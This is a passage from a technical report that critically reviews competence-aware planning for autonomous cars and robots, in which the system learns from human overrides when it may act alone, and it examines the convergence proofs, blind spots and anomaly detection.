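This may be partly because an inconsistent person sometimes overrides the car for no reason. Under supervision, a random signal is an override half the time, so a person with a consistency of 0.8 overrides one in ten manoeuvres that their own rules would accept, compared with one in twenty at 0.9 and none at 1.0. The car needs more records to tell these random overrides from real objections.

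Random overrides could also delay permission to act alone. Basich and colleagues simulated the human's answer with a rule that granted unsupervised autonomy whenever the likelihood of an override was below 15 per cent. The paper does not specify whether this likelihood was the car's own estimate or the simulated person's true rate. If it was the car's estimate, a few random overrides could raise it above 15 per cent even when the true rate was 10 per cent, which would postpone permission. The permission would also not be an independent check, because the car's estimate would determine both whether it asked and what answer it received.

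A fourth simulated person started with a consistency of 0.6 and improved by 0.1 after each trip, to represent someone getting to know the car. The car learned about as fast with this person as with one whose consistency was 0.9 or 1.0 from the start. Basich and colleagues conclude that a person's poor initial understanding of the car need not slow its learning much if that understanding improves steadily. But at that rate the person was perfectly consistent by the fifth trip, so the result is much weaker evidence about drivers who take months to work out what the car can do.

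### Passing the parked truck

In the 2022 paper's truck example, the person's rules for overriding the car depended on what it could see. The person overrode the car if it went without a view of the oncoming lane or while an oncoming vehicle had not given way. The person also overrode it for being too cautious, such as stopping when the oncoming lane was visibly empty or edging out further when it already had a view. The car started with only human control and supervised autonomy, and faced the same situation on every trip.

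The car reached 100 per cent level-optimality in the states it could encounter after slightly more than 100 signals, but it did not do so across all possible states because it never visited some of them. The predicted cost of getting past the truck fell as the car learned.

Because all of these signals were overrides, a real driver would have had to take control more than 100 times, sometimes in the path of oncoming traffic, before the car had fully learned this one manoeuvre. Many of the overrides may have happened because the car was waiting needlessly, and some of the benefit came earlier. Even so, this is a lot to ask of one car owner, and more realistic for a manufacturer's test drivers.

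Basich and colleagues attribute the slower learning to a stricter condition for unsupervised autonomy. The likelihood of an override had to be below 5 per cent, compared with 15 per cent in the navigation experiment. With the simple counting method described earlier, the car would need 5 supervised attempts in a row without an override to get below 15 per cent, and 19 to get below 5 per cent. The stricter limit also requires a more consistent driver, because someone who overrides one acceptable manoeuvre in ten at random has a true override rate above 5 per cent, however well the car drives.

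In an earlier version of the truck problem, in the 2020 paper, the car needed fewer signals. It reached almost 90 per cent level-optimality with fewer than 60, most of them within the first 20 trips. The two figures are hard to compare because the 2020 car could also ask for approval before entering the oncoming lane, and a vehicle behind it could move up and block its way back. The 2020 figure is also for a lower level of success over a different set of states.

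### What happened on a real vehicle

Basich and colleagues report no tests on a real vehicle in their 2020 paper. In the conclusion, they list experiments with humans on an autonomous vehicle prototype as future work.

In earlier work involving some of the same researchers, Svegliato, Wray and colleagues tested a planner that switches to special procedures when a vehicle meets a situation its main model does not cover. They reported success in simulation and on a working prototype. The planner does not learn levels of autonomy from human feedback.

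Carmakers were also interested in competence-aware planning. Nissan North America, Renault and the University of Massachusetts described it in a patent application, *Introspective Competence Modeling for AV Decision Making* (Basich, Witwicki and colleagues, 2021), but the application is not evidence that the system worked on the road.

The 2022 paper includes some data from a real car. Basich and colleagues put a competence-aware model on a prototype that could either drive under supervision or hand over full control. They recorded when two safety drivers braked or accelerated while the car was driving, and calculated how strongly three types of override correlated with each of 11 features in the model.

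The two drivers reacted to partly different things. One feature had a correlation of −0.55 with one type of override for the second driver, but only −0.17 for the first. Basich and colleagues conclude that no single feedback model fits everyone, and that the car's model probably lacked some of the features the drivers reacted to. In support, they state that no correlation was stronger than 0.4 in either direction, but their table has two stronger ones, −0.55 and −0.41, both for the second driver.

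The paper does not give the number of overrides or the distance driven, so readers cannot tell how much of the difference between the drivers is due to chance. It also has no figures on whether the prototype became better at predicting overrides, asked for a new level of autonomy, or needed less help over time.

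## Does the learning converge, and to what?

In simulation, competence-aware cars settled on a level of autonomy for each manoeuvre after a few dozen to a few hundred signals. Basich and colleagues also prove that, under certain assumptions, such a system will always settle. As signals accumulate, the car's predictions of the human's responses approach the true frequencies, and eventually another signal no longer changes which level looks best. A car that starts with no permissions the human would refuse never gains such a permission. It ends up acting at its competence, which is the level with the lowest expected cost given how the human really responds.

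"In the end" means in the limit of infinitely many signals. The theorems do not give a rate, so they can't be used to predict how long a car will take to get there.

### What the theorems state and why they hold

The result about predictions concerns the feedback profile λ. Let λₜ be the car's estimate after t signals for a given state, action and level, and let λ_H be the human's true distribution of responses. Then

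$$\lambda_t(\bar s,\bar a)\;\to\;\lambda_H(\bar s,\bar a)\quad\text{as } t\to\infty$$

The proof uses the law of large numbers. If a driver overrides a supervised left turn three times in ten, the share of overrides in the car's records approaches 0.3 as the turns accumulate, whether or not the driver has good reasons.

To show that further signals stop mattering, Basich and colleagues use the *expected value of sample information* (EVSI), which is how much the car can expect to save by seeing one more signal before it chooses a level. Written in terms of cost, it is

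$$\mathrm{EVSI}=\min_{l}\mathbb{E}[q(l)]-\mathbb{E}_{\sigma}\Big[\min_{l}\mathbb{E}[q(l)\mid\sigma]\Big]$$

Here q(l) is the expected total cost of the action at level l, and σ is the next signal. The first term is the cost of the level that looks best now. The second is the average cost if the car waits for the signal and then chooses.

Suppose a car with the Amherst costs chooses only between handing over and supervision, and estimates the chance of an override with the simple counting method. After eight overrides in a row, its estimate is 0.9, the break-even point, where handing over and supervision each cost the human 10. Another override would leave the lowest cost at 10, while a silence would reduce the cost of supervision to about 9.2. Since the estimated chance of silence is one in ten, the next signal lowers the expected cost by about 0.08. With ten times as many records and the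 same estimate, it lowers the expected cost by about 0.009.

In the limit, the estimate stops changing, so a new signal cannot change the choice and therefore has no value. Basich and colleagues call such a system *λ-stationary*.

The measure accounts for only the next signal, so it can be misleading. Before the same car has learned anything, it estimates the chance of an override at one half and the cost of supervision at 6. A single override would raise that cost to 7.7, which is still below 10, so the EVSI is already zero, even though nine overrides in a row would change the car's choice.

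As described earlier, gated exploration keeps a level-safe system level-safe. Formally, κₜ(s, a) is always a subset of κ_H(s, a), the set of levels that the human would ever grant.

The theorem's weak point is its assumption that the system starts out level-safe, because designers choose the first profile before they know the driver. The Amherst profile allowed unsupervised driving on clear roads from the first trip. If a driver would never have agreed to that, the system did not start out level-safe and the theorem does not apply.

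The main theorem concerns level-optimality. A system is level-optimal if, in every state, its policy carries out the chosen action a at the competence level χ:

$$\pi^*(\bar s)=(a,\chi(\bar s,a)),\qquad \chi(\bar s,a)=\arg\min_{l\in L}\,q^*(\bar s,(a,l);\lambda_H)$$

Basich and colleagues assume that the car tries new levels through gated exploration until the EVSI falls below a small threshold everywhere, then always uses the permitted level with the lowest expected cost. By then its predictions are close to the truth, so it can identify the best of its permitted levels. There is also a nonzero chance that gated exploration has added the competence level to the permitted levels, in which case the car now uses that level.

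That last step is less rigorous than the others. A nonzero chance becomes near certainty only if the car keeps asking, but the rule ends exploration at some finite point. A driver who grants one request in fifty may not have granted the right one by then. The one-signal measure makes this more likely because it can fall to zero very early. The theorem would be more secure if the car kept asking, but the driver would have to handle more requests.

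### Does a person respond in a fixed way?

The proof uses a version of the law of large numbers that requires signals to be independent draws from one fixed distribution. This distribution may depend on the state, the action and the level, but not on the date or on earlier events.

Real drivers probably break both conditions. A driver who is anxious one evening may override six manoeuvres in a row, and those six signals carry less information than six from different days. This dependence is the milder problem, because averages of dependent signals still converge, though more slowly, if the dependence fades with time.

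A change in the distribution of human feedback is a more serious problem. Basich and colleagues concede that a fixed distribution implies that the human knows the system well from the start, which may be unrealistic. They expect people's responses to settle as they watch the car, provided its abilities stay the same, and argue that a limited number of early mistakes cannot affect what the system eventually learns. To help responses settle sooner, they suggest a training phase and standard criteria for feedback that the human learns beforehand.

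The reply is correct about the limit, but early mistakes can distort the estimate for a long time. If a nervous new owner overrides a manoeuvre 20 times and then never again, a car that uses a plain average needs 114 supervised attempts without an override before its estimate of the override rate falls below 15 per cent, and 381 before it falls below 5 per cent. Designers could make the car discount old signals, but then its estimate would keep fluctuating and the proof would no longer apply. The condition that abilities stay fixed is also hard to meet for a car that receives software updates.

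Mahmud and colleagues simulated a case in which the assumption fails. A drone took photographs with help from an operator who was sometimes busy, but the basic competence-aware system could not observe when. It levelled off at 78 per cent level-optimality because it learned one average for several conditions. An extended version that could observe the operator's condition reached 100 per cent. Mahmud and colleagues prove that the guarantees carry over to the extended version, assuming it can always observe that condition and encounters every combination often enough.

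Basich and colleagues also assume that the human's consistency never falls below some minimum, ε.

The convergence proofs do not use this assumption. An average converges to the true frequency even if a person overrides at random half the time, but inconsistency can change what that frequency is. In an example from Basich and colleagues, a robot can push doors open but cannot pull them open, and its model does not distinguish the two. A person who correctly approves only the push doors will look erratic to the robot. The robot will still converge to its competence for "doors", but this may be a low level, with a human helping at doors it could have opened. Consistency therefore affects how useful the limit is, and it matters for the methods that search for missing features.

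### Rare situations and unreachable levels

The theorems also assume that no state-action pair is *starved*, meaning that the car keeps receiving signals for every action in every state. For example, the car cannot learn how a driver responds to a U-turn in snow if it never makes one.

Rare weather and the detours round downtown Amherst cause starvation, but the planner can also starve a level of feedback in a place the car visits daily. With the simple counting method, the car hands over a manoeuvre if the first nine attempts are all overridden. For a driver who overrides half the time, that happens by chance once in 512 cases. The car then gets no more feedback about supervision there, so nothing corrects its estimate, even though supervision would cost the human 6 on average and handing over costs 10. Such errors are more likely when the costs of two levels are closer together.

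Gated exploration does not solve this, because it only adds permissions, and the car already has the one it needs. To prevent starvation, a designer would have to make the car occasionally repeat supervised manoeuvres even when they seem not worth doing, which would burden the driver.

The remaining condition is that the competence level must be *reachable*, meaning that the car can get there from its starting levels by moving between adjacent levels, each of which the human is willing to grant. For example, a driver who dislikes supervising might overtake themselves, or let the car overtake alone on an empty road, but never agree to supervise it. If the car starts with only human control and verified autonomy, it must obtain supervised autonomy before it can ask to act alone. The driver always refuses supervised autonomy, so the car never gets to act alone, even though that is its competence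 level and the driver would allow it.

Gated exploration can find the right level only if that level is reachable, but this limit is reasonable because the car must show what it can do under supervision before it acts alone. Basich and colleagues defend gated exploration on these safety grounds, but they simply assume that the right level is reachable. The condition is easy to meet in their 2022 simulations, because the car starts with every level except unsupervised autonomy, including the adjacent one.

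### The cheapest level and the permitted level

The definition of competence does not fit well with the main theorem. The following argument is this report's analysis of the published definitions and costs, not a finding by Basich and colleagues.

Competence is defined as the level with the lowest cost among all levels, but the theorem requires the human to permit that level. In the Amherst simulation, unsupervised driving (level 3) has no human cost, nobody is watching to override it, and every manoeuvre at an intersection succeeds. A left turn therefore costs 10 unsupervised and 20 if the human drives. Under supervision, it costs 11 plus 10 times the chance of an override. Unsupervised driving has the lowest cost at every intersection, even one where a watching driver would override the turn nineteen times in twenty.

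Read literally, then, the car's competence is level 3 at every intersection in town. But Basich and colleagues state in their appendix that wherever the simulated human would refuse or override an action, the competence is no autonomy. In *Improving Competence for Reliable Autonomy*, Basich and colleagues similarly expect a low competence where the human is likely to object. These statements fit a different definition, in which the car picks the cheapest level among those the human would permit:

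$$\chi'(\bar s,a)=\arg\min_{l\in\kappa_H(\bar s,a)}\,q^*(\bar s,(a,l);\lambda_H)$$

The proof works much as before with this definition. Under the literal definition, the theorem does not apply to any intersection where the driver would never grant unsupervised autonomy, because the system cannot reach the "right" level there.

At those intersections, only the human's gate prevents the car from acting alone. However accurate the feedback profile becomes, the planner would still choose to act alone if the gate allowed it. Better predictions only help it plan a route and choose between handing over control and driving under supervision.

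Letting a passenger intervene at level 3 would not change this. If each override carries a penalty of 10, as it does under supervision, the human's penalty for unsupervised driving is at most 10, no more than for handing over control. A realistic penalty for accidents would change it, as it does in the truck simulation.

The more often the car repeats a request, the more likely the driver is to approve it by mistake. If a distracted driver mistakenly says yes to one request in a hundred, there is a 63 per cent chance of at least one yes in 100 independent requests, and a 95 per cent chance in 300. The car keeps the permission after a single mistaken yes, and the system still counts as level-safe. The convergence proof depends on such approvals, because it requires the human to eventually grant every reachable level that they might grant. A practical system would need to limit how often the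 car may repeat a request, or ask the driver to confirm the answer.

### How many signals does it take?

Since the theorems give no rate, a standard bound can supply a rough one. *Hoeffding's inequality* limits how far the average of n independent yes-or-no signals is likely to stray from the true probability p. If p̂ is the observed share of overrides, then

$$\Pr\big(|\hat p-p|\ge t\big)\le 2e^{-2nt^2}$$

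To estimate an override probability to within 0.05 with 95 per cent confidence, set t to 0.05 and the right-hand side to 0.05. This gives

$$n\ge\frac{\ln 40}{2\times 0.05^2}\approx 738$$

A driver who lets the car try the same turn in the same conditions twice a day would need just over a year to supply 738 signals, and these would cover only one manoeuvre in one state at one level. The truck simulation has 150 combinations of state and action, so learning each one separately under supervision would take about 110,000 signals, whereas the simulated car needed slightly more than 100.

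The bound is cautious because it holds for any value of p. The usual approximation gives 385 signals if the driver overrides half the time and 73 if they override one time in twenty. But this accounts for only a small part of the difference.

Most of it comes from the car only having to decide which side of the break-even point the driver is on. If supervision is worthwhile up to an override rate of 90 per cent, the car does not need to know whether the driver overrides 5 or 10 per cent of left turns. The same inequality gives much smaller numbers when the driver's override rate is far from the break-even point.

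| What the car has to establish | Margin | Signals needed |
|---|---|---|
| Any override probability, to within 0.05 | 0.05 | 738 |
| That a driver who overrides 5% of the time is below a 15% limit for acting alone | 0.10 | 185 |
| That a driver who overrides 50% of the time is below the 90% break-even point | 0.40 | 12 |
| That a driver who overrides 5% of the time is below the 90% break-even point | 0.85 | 3 |

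The simulated people made these margins unusually wide where they accepted the car's driving. With a consistency of 0.9, they overrode such manoeuvres 5 per cent of the time, so three signals would be enough to determine whether supervision was better than handing over control.

Where the person objected, supervision and handing over had nearly the same cost. A person with a consistency of 0.9 overrode 95 per cent of the manoeuvres they disliked, just above the break-even point. At 0.8 the rate was exactly 90 per cent, so at an intersection the two options had equal cost and no number of signals could establish a better choice. This may be another reason why the car needed about twice as many signals with the less consistent person. A wrong choice this close to the break-even point adds little cost. At 95 per cent, choosing supervision wastes half a unit per manoeuvre.

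The second row of the table is less reassuring because the simulated gate compared the estimated likelihood of an override with its limit without accounting for uncertainty in the estimate. With the simple count, five attempts without an override are enough to meet the 15 per cent limit, but a driver whose true override rate is 30 per cent would let five in a row pass about one time in six. The simulations included no such driver. For real drivers, a gate that required 95 per cent confidence would need far more signals than the experiments suggest.

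Shared data explains the rest of the difference, since the random forest uses each signal as evidence about many similar situations. However, the proof treats each state and action separately and relies on averaging the signals for that pair alone. A forest's prediction for one intersection also depends on signals from elsewhere, so the law of large numbers does not guarantee that it approaches the truth. The proofs therefore cover a slower learner than the one Basich and colleagues tested.

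### Where the car has been and where it has not

Because starvation is common, the share of states in which a car acts at its competence depends heavily on which states are counted. In the group's 2020 simulations, a robot that repeated a single task was level-optimal in nearly 100 per cent of the states it could still encounter, but in only about 90 per cent of all states. The 2022 truck simulation showed the same pattern, and Basich and colleagues note that the car could not have reached some of the states where it was not level-optimal.

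The lower figure may hardly matter for a car that only does one job. Basich and colleagues point out that performance can come close to the best possible while parts of the problem remain unlearned. A delivery robot, for example, doesn't need to learn about doors it will never use.

The higher figure can overstate what the system has learned, however. The states a car can encounter depend on its policy, so the score can rise because the car has learned the right level for an intersection or because it has stopped going there. Both measures also count every state equally. A car that uses the wrong level in one state out of a hundred scores 99 per cent, whether the error is an unnecessary request on an empty road or unsupervised driving past a school.

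The gap matters when the task changes. A new destination, a road closure or a passenger's detour can take the car into the states it never learned about, where its predictions depend on the initial guess or on what it has generalized from other places.

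## What does the robot do in a situation it has not met?

A competence-aware car can lack knowledge about a situation in several ways. Suppose it has only crossed quiet intersections and its route now includes a crowded one. Its model has a state for the crowded intersection but no records of how the person responds there, so this is an *unvisited state*. If an ambulance approaches and the model has no feature for emergency vehicles, the car treats it as ordinary traffic and keeps driving. Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues (2018) call this a *blind spot* in *Discovering Blind Spots in Reinforcement Learning*. If the car reaches a flooded road that matches none of its states, it is in an *unmodelled situation*.

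The planner always returns an action for a state the robot has not visited, though the action may be a poor one. It cannot detect blind spots, and it has no plan for situations its model does not cover.

### Why an ignorant planner goes ahead

Before the car in the Amherst simulation has any records, it puts the chance of an override at one half. A supervised attempt then has an expected human cost of 1 + 0.5 × 10 = 6, compared with 10 for handing over control and 2 + 0.5 × (3 + 10) = 8.5 for asking first and handing over after a refusal. The car therefore attempts the manoeuvre under supervision.

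An estimate of one half could also come from 1,000 attempts with 500 overrides. The planner uses only the average, so it treats the two cases alike, and uncertainty does not make the car more cautious. The car is cautious in new places because of its autonomy profile. If the profile allowed unsupervised driving at that intersection, the car would choose it on the first visit, at a human cost of 0.

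Learning by trial and error is reasonable if the learner can recover from any mistake, which most learning theory assumes. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, point out that a car cannot make up for a crash by driving well afterwards. In their simplest example, an agent has two untried actions, one leading to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. No method can guarantee the right choice without outside information.

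### Setting the starting profile

Basich and colleagues advise keeping the profile tight where failure is serious, but this leaves open how tight it should be. As a rough calculation, suppose a supervisor would prevent every failure, so that acting alone saves only the effort of watching. If a failure is 1,000 times as bad as that effort, acting alone is worthwhile only if the car fails less than about once in 1,000 attempts. Designers would need about 3,000 attempts without a failure to establish that with 95 per cent confidence. If a failure is only 100 times as bad, they would need about 300.

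Nobody can run 3,000 tests in every state, so designers have to set permissions by broad category, as the Amherst profile does for clear roads, intersections and obstructions. These rules also cover unvisited states, but they can refer only to features in the model. Basich and colleagues give snow as a technical reason to forbid autonomous driving, yet the basic Amherst model does not record the weather, so its profile would let the car drive unsupervised on any road classed as clear, even in a snowstorm.

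A profile that allows at most supervised autonomy also depends on the supervisor. In the truck simulation, Basich and colleagues expected the person to be alert and ready to take over from the start.

### Making the estimate itself cautious

Designers could also build caution into the feedback profile. A pessimistic version of the simple counting method could start with 19 imaginary overrides and one silence, instead of one of each. Or the car could plan with an upper confidence bound, the highest override rate that is still plausible given its records. The table shows how many supervised attempts in a row without an override the car would need under each rule, using the Amherst costs.

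| | Even start | Pessimistic start | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Override rate before any attempt | 50% | 95% | 100% |
| Attempts until supervision costs less than handing over | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Attempts until the rate is below 15% | 5 | 107 | 19 |
| Attempts until the rate is below 5% | 19 | 361 | 59 |

Basich and colleagues did not use either alternative in their experiments. Both would make the car hand over control in a state it had not visited, so the car would never make the two supervised attempts that would change its plan. Someone would have to arrange those first attempts, for example in a training phase with a safety driver.

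The upper bound looks like the better choice. It distinguishes a state with no records from one with 500 overrides in 1,000 attempts, and it lets the car ask to act alone after far less evidence than the pessimistic start requires.

### Borrowing feedback from similar states

The starting estimate of one half matters less once the car has some records, because the random forest can use them to make estimates for similar states the car has not visited.

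Applying what the car learns across intersections and headings can greatly reduce the feedback it needs. At an Amherst intersection, the simulated person's rules depend on whether there is a pedestrian, whether something blocks the view, and how many other vehicles there are, from zero to four. That makes 20 combinations for each manoeuvre. If the car learned every intersection and heading separately, a map with 12 intersections and four headings would have 960 combinations for each manoeuvre.

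After 150 trips between varying rooms, the simulated delivery robot used the right level in about 95 per cent of all states on the campus, compared with about 90 per cent for a robot that repeated one delivery and received a similar number of signals. Basich and colleagues conclude that a robot with such varied experience could perform close to optimally on a new task from the start. However, the robot with varied trips also visited more of the campus, so the difference doesn't show how much generalization contributed.

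In the truck problem, where a wrong inference can cause a crash, Basich and colleagues restricted generalization for permissions as well as predictions. They still allowed generalization from one single-lane road to another, which is sensible if the roads are alike but could go wrong if the second has a sharp bend that the model does not include.

A random forest gives a prediction for any state, even one unlike any in its records. Plaut and colleagues' agent instead measures how similar the current state is to earlier ones, using old feedback when it finds a similar state and asking a mentor when it doesn't. This relies on *local generalization*, which *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) informally describes as the assumption that if the mentor said an action was safe for a similar input, it is probably safe for this one.

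Plaut and colleagues prove that the agent's average shortfall relative to the mentor and its rate of questions both approach zero over time, even when some mistakes are irreversible. But their bound on the total shortfall after T steps grows in proportion to

$$T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$$

where n is the number of dimensions needed to describe a state. Halving the guaranteed average shortfall takes 16 times as long with one dimension and about 4,000 times as long with five. The agent can also measure distance only in features it records, so a road with an ambulance may be at distance zero from a road without one.

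### Blind spots

The formal definition from Ramakrishnan and colleagues concerns a robot that trained in a simulator and then works in a richer real world. Several real situations can look like the same simulator state s. That state is a blind spot if the robot's chosen action π(s) is unacceptable in at least one of them:

$$B(s)=1 \iff \exists\, s_{\text{real}} \text{ that looks like } s \text{ with } A(s_{\text{real}},\pi(s))=1$$

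Here A is 1 for an unacceptable action and 0 for an acceptable one. One reliable objection proves that a state is a blind spot, but a state may still be unsafe after any number of approvals. For example, if one drive in 500 involves an ambulance, a car has an 82 per cent chance of completing 100 supervised drives without meeting one.

A competence-aware system handles an unfamiliar situation badly because it averages over all the situations it represents as the same state. Suppose the driver overrides the car whenever there is an ambulance and at no other time, and the override rate settles at 0.2 per cent. The car predicts this rate accurately, and the rate is far below the 5 per cent limit for acting alone in the truck simulation. The car may therefore get permission to drive unsupervised in that state, even when there is an ambulance. The convergence theorems do not prevent this, since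 they concern states as the car represents them.

Ramakrishnan and colleagues train a separate model to predict blind spots. They first estimate how unreliable the human's labels are and combine the labels for each state. A random forest then predicts which other states are likely to be blind spots. Blind spots are rare, so the method gives them extra weight in training and corrects the predicted probabilities afterwards. The robot asks for help wherever the predicted probability exceeds a threshold. The method assumes that the feature the robot doesn't record is correlated with something it does record. For example, whether a vehicle is an ambulance might be correlated with its size or colour.

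The method was tested in two simple video games with a simulated expert. In a version of FlappyBird, an agent learned to fly a bird high and swoop down between pipes. In the test version, some pipes were copper, which made flying high dangerous, but the agent could not observe what the pipes were made of. The table gives the results with a lenient expert, who objected only to serious mistakes.

| How the agent learned where to ask | Reward | Share of steps with a request |
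|---|---|---|
| Always asks | 12.66 | 100% |
| Never asks | −316.17 | 0% |
| Expert corrected the agent as it flew | −125.44 | 14% |
| Agent watched the expert and marked every difference as an error | −186.46 | 23% |
| Agent watched the expert, who then reviewed the differences | −373.46 | 5% |

When the agent learned from corrections, it closed 58 per cent of the performance gap between never asking and always asking, while asking for help on only one step in seven. When it learned from reviewed demonstrations, it did worse than if it had never asked. The expert flew low from the beginning and, on review, accepted the agent's higher path early in the flight. The agent therefore had no labels from the dangerous positions its own flying would lead to.

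This favours supervised autonomy as a source of information, because an override corrects what the car itself was doing. When the person drives from the start, the car encounters few of the situations its own mistakes would create.

Predictions were weaker for states outside the training data. In the other game, Ramakrishnan and colleagues measured them with the F1 score, which penalizes both missed blind spots and false alarms and equals 1 for a perfect model. With the lenient expert, the score was 0.70 when labels came from randomly chosen states, 0.52 with corrections and 0.15 with reviewed demonstrations. Real people do not give feedback on randomly chosen states, so the two lower scores are more relevant.

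A robot's uncertainty about what to do is not a reliable sign that it needs help either. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (2024), a game-playing agent asked for help when unsure which action to take. In the test levels, the coin was in an unfamiliar place, the middle of the level. The agent rarely asked for help when it reached the coin, and asked repeatedly only after it had made a mistake. It still did better than an agent that received no help.

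In another approach, by Basich and colleagues, the car looks for the missing feature among those its sensors already record and adds it to the planning model.

### Detecting what the model leaves out

A planner that receives only its own list of states cannot recognize a flooded road as something new. Recent systems therefore compare sensor data with records of normal operation. *Reliable Robotic Task Execution in the Face of Anomalies* (2025) describes a robot that reaches for a door handle with a camera on its wrist. The robot stores numerical summaries z₁, z₂ and so on of the images from normal runs. The current view, zₜ, counts as anomalous if it is too far from all of them:

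$$\min_k d(z_t,z_k)>\tau^*$$

An object that covers the handle can trigger the alarm even if the robot has no concept of that object.

In *RC-NF* (2026), a similar alarm triggers a change of control. A monitor estimates how likely the current images and arm movements would be in a normal run of the task. If the surroundings have changed so much that the plan no longer fits, RC-NF alerts a human operator or a planner that uses a language model. If only the arm has drifted out of position, the task is still valid. The robot's usual controller resumes once conditions are familiar again.

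The uncertainty threshold largely determines how often a robot stops. In *When in Doubt, Plan It Out* (2026), a fast controller pauses for a slower planner when its uncertainty exceeds 0.1. Its average uncertainty on familiar observations was about 0.09, so it could pause often even in familiar situations unless its uncertainty there varies very little.

False alarms are a problem even for accurate detectors. In *Out of Distribution Detection in Self-adaptive Robots with AI-powered Digital Twins* (2025), the detector could correctly classify about 95 per cent of both familiar and unfamiliar cases on a ship and on an indoor mobile robot. If one situation in 1,000 is unfamiliar, that means roughly 50 false alarms for every real one. Using the Amherst costs, the cost to the human per real alarm would be about 500 units if the robot handed over control each time, and about 50 plus any overrides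 if it asked for supervision instead. A competence-aware system could therefore ask for supervision after a weak alarm and hand over control only after a strong one.

For cases where no human can respond in time, *Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning* (Ganai, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) presents FORTRESS, which prepares an escape plan during normal operation. A model that interprets images marks possible refuges, such as an empty flat roof where a drone could land. A language model lists dangers, such as being near a person or a heat source. When an alarm sounds, the robot plans a path to a refuge and avoids places whose descriptions are unusually similar to one of those dangers. It can learn to treat a ladder as safe and a person on a ladder as unsafe without having seen an accident.

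FORTRESS had a balanced accuracy of 0.90, the average of its success rates on unsafe and safe descriptions, on data from a four-legged robot in a room under construction. The best reasoning model that Ganai and colleagues queried directly reached 0.87, but such models are too slow for an emergency. FORTRESS reached 0.90 with the best of three language-processing components, and only 0.73 and 0.66 with the other two. A different component was best on each of the three datasets, so a designer who had to choose one in advance might get much lower accuracy.

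FORTRESS also assumes that a separate monitor has already raised the alarm. *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (2026) identifies this step, detecting when a robot's model omits something consequential, as a remaining challenge. It proposes testing whether the robot recognizes its model's limits by deliberately leaving relevant objects out of the model. None of the competence-aware experiments described so far tests a robot with an object entirely outside its model.

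### When old feedback goes stale

A familiar situation can become unfamiliar without any visible change. Suppose a car has made 200 supervised left turns without an override, and a software update then makes it turn so badly that the driver overrides half its attempts. With the simple counting method, the estimated override rate rises above 15 per cent only after about 84 more turns. If the car counted only its latest 50 turns, the estimate would pass 15 per cent after about 16.

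If the car was already making the turn unsupervised, the old permission still applies. Basich and colleagues list faster relearning after a change in abilities as future work.

One remedy is to attach a version to each record. *Self-Aware Recursively Self-Improving Agents for Personal Singularity* (2026), a design proposal for software agents, estimates an agent's ability at each type of task only from verified outcomes, and suggests that the estimate could depend on the version of the environment. After an update, a car could similarly return to its starting autonomy profile and give its old records less weight.

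When conditions recur, the age of feedback is a poor guide to its relevance. In December, feedback from the previous winter may be more useful than feedback from September, but the car can select it only if its model includes the season or the state of the road. After road works, the car treats a newly built intersection as an unvisited state and starts with the cautious profile. But a rebuilt intersection that keeps its old label on the map is a blind spot, because the car applies feedback about the old layout.

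It is harder to determine when wear or damage began than when an update was installed. *Breaking the Epistemic Trap* (2026) gives the example of a robot that drifts off course because of a loose wheel. The robot's position errors alone don't show whether its location estimate is wrong or its mechanics are faulty. A competence-aware car with such a fault would link the resulting overrides to the intersections where they happened, and it might keep avoiding those intersections after a mechanic had fixed the wheel.

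## What if the robot cannot see what the human is reacting to?

A missing feature can prevent a robot from learning when to act alone. Basich and colleagues describe a robot that can open push doors but not pull doors, and does not record which kind each door is. Suppose that six doors in ten are push doors and that the person in charge approves only those. In the robot's records, approvals then seem random, at a rate of 60 per cent. More feedback does not help, because 60 per cent is the correct rate for doors in general.

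With the Amherst costs, supervising the robot has an average cost to the human of 1 + 10 × 0.4 = 5 per door, compared with 10 for opening the door by hand. The robot therefore has someone watch it at every door, including the six in ten that it could open alone. It is also unlikely to get permission to act alone, since an override rate of 40 per cent is far above the 15 per cent limit in the navigation simulation.

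The robot also chooses worse routes. Suppose one route has three push doors and another has one pull door. The robot estimates that the first will cost the human 15 and the second 5, so it takes the second. The person then has to watch and take over at the pull door, at an actual cost of 11. A robot that could tell the doors apart, and had permission to open push doors alone, would take the first route and need no help.

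Basich and colleagues developed a method called *iterative state space refinement* for this problem. The robot records some data that it does not use for planning. The method searches this data for a feature that explains the person's apparent inconsistency, and adds that feature to the planning model. The person does not have to do anything extra.

### Evidence from two safety drivers

Designers may leave out a feature because it does not affect how well the car drives. Basich and colleagues give the example of another vehicle waiting behind the car at the parked truck. That vehicle does not make passing any safer, but the person may feel pressured and take over while the car is correctly waiting for oncoming traffic.

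The table gives more of the correlations for the two safety drivers on the group's prototype vehicle. The paper identifies the features and override types only by number.

| Feature | Type of override | Driver 1 | Driver 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 0.375 | 0.384 |
| 5 | 1 | −0.379 | −0.372 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.267 | −0.197 |
| 1 | 3 | −0.055 | −0.410 |
| 11 | 3 | −0.168 | −0.549 |

The two drivers' correlations were almost the same for features 4 and 5, but opposite for feature 3. The two correlations that exceed the paper's stated maximum of 0.4 in size are in the last two rows. They do little to weaken the argument that the model lacks features, because even −0.549 accounts for only about 30 per cent of the variation in that type of override.

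Still, weak correlations with single features do not prove that the model is missing a feature. A driver might react to a combination of features the model already has, such as a pedestrian and a blocked view. A better test would be to predict the overrides from all 11 features at once, but the paper does not report such a test.

### How refinement works

The method divides the features that the robot can record into *active* features, which the planner uses, and *inactive* features, which the robot only stores. For the delivery robot, whether a door is open might be active, while its colour, size and opening mechanism are inactive. Making every feature active from the start would slow down planning.

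The robot then looks for *indiscriminate* states, in which it cannot predict the person's response to some action with confidence. A state is indiscriminate if, for at least one action, even the most likely signal has too low a probability:

$$\max_{\sigma}\lambda(\sigma\mid \bar s,\bar a)\le 1-\delta$$

Designers choose δ, called the discrimination slack. If δ is 0.1, the robot must be more than 90 per cent sure of one signal. The closed door fails this test because its most likely signal, approval, has a probability of only 60 per cent.

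The slack, δ, has to allow for human error. If the person gives the right signal at least 95 per cent of the time, δ must be above 0.05, or ordinary mistakes could make a state look indiscriminate. With four possible signals, it must also be below 0.75, because the most likely signal always has a probability of at least 25 per cent. The 2020 and 2021 papers report a δ of 0.95, but at that value no state would ever be flagged. Since the robots in those experiments did add features, 0.95 was presumably the required confidence rather than the slack.

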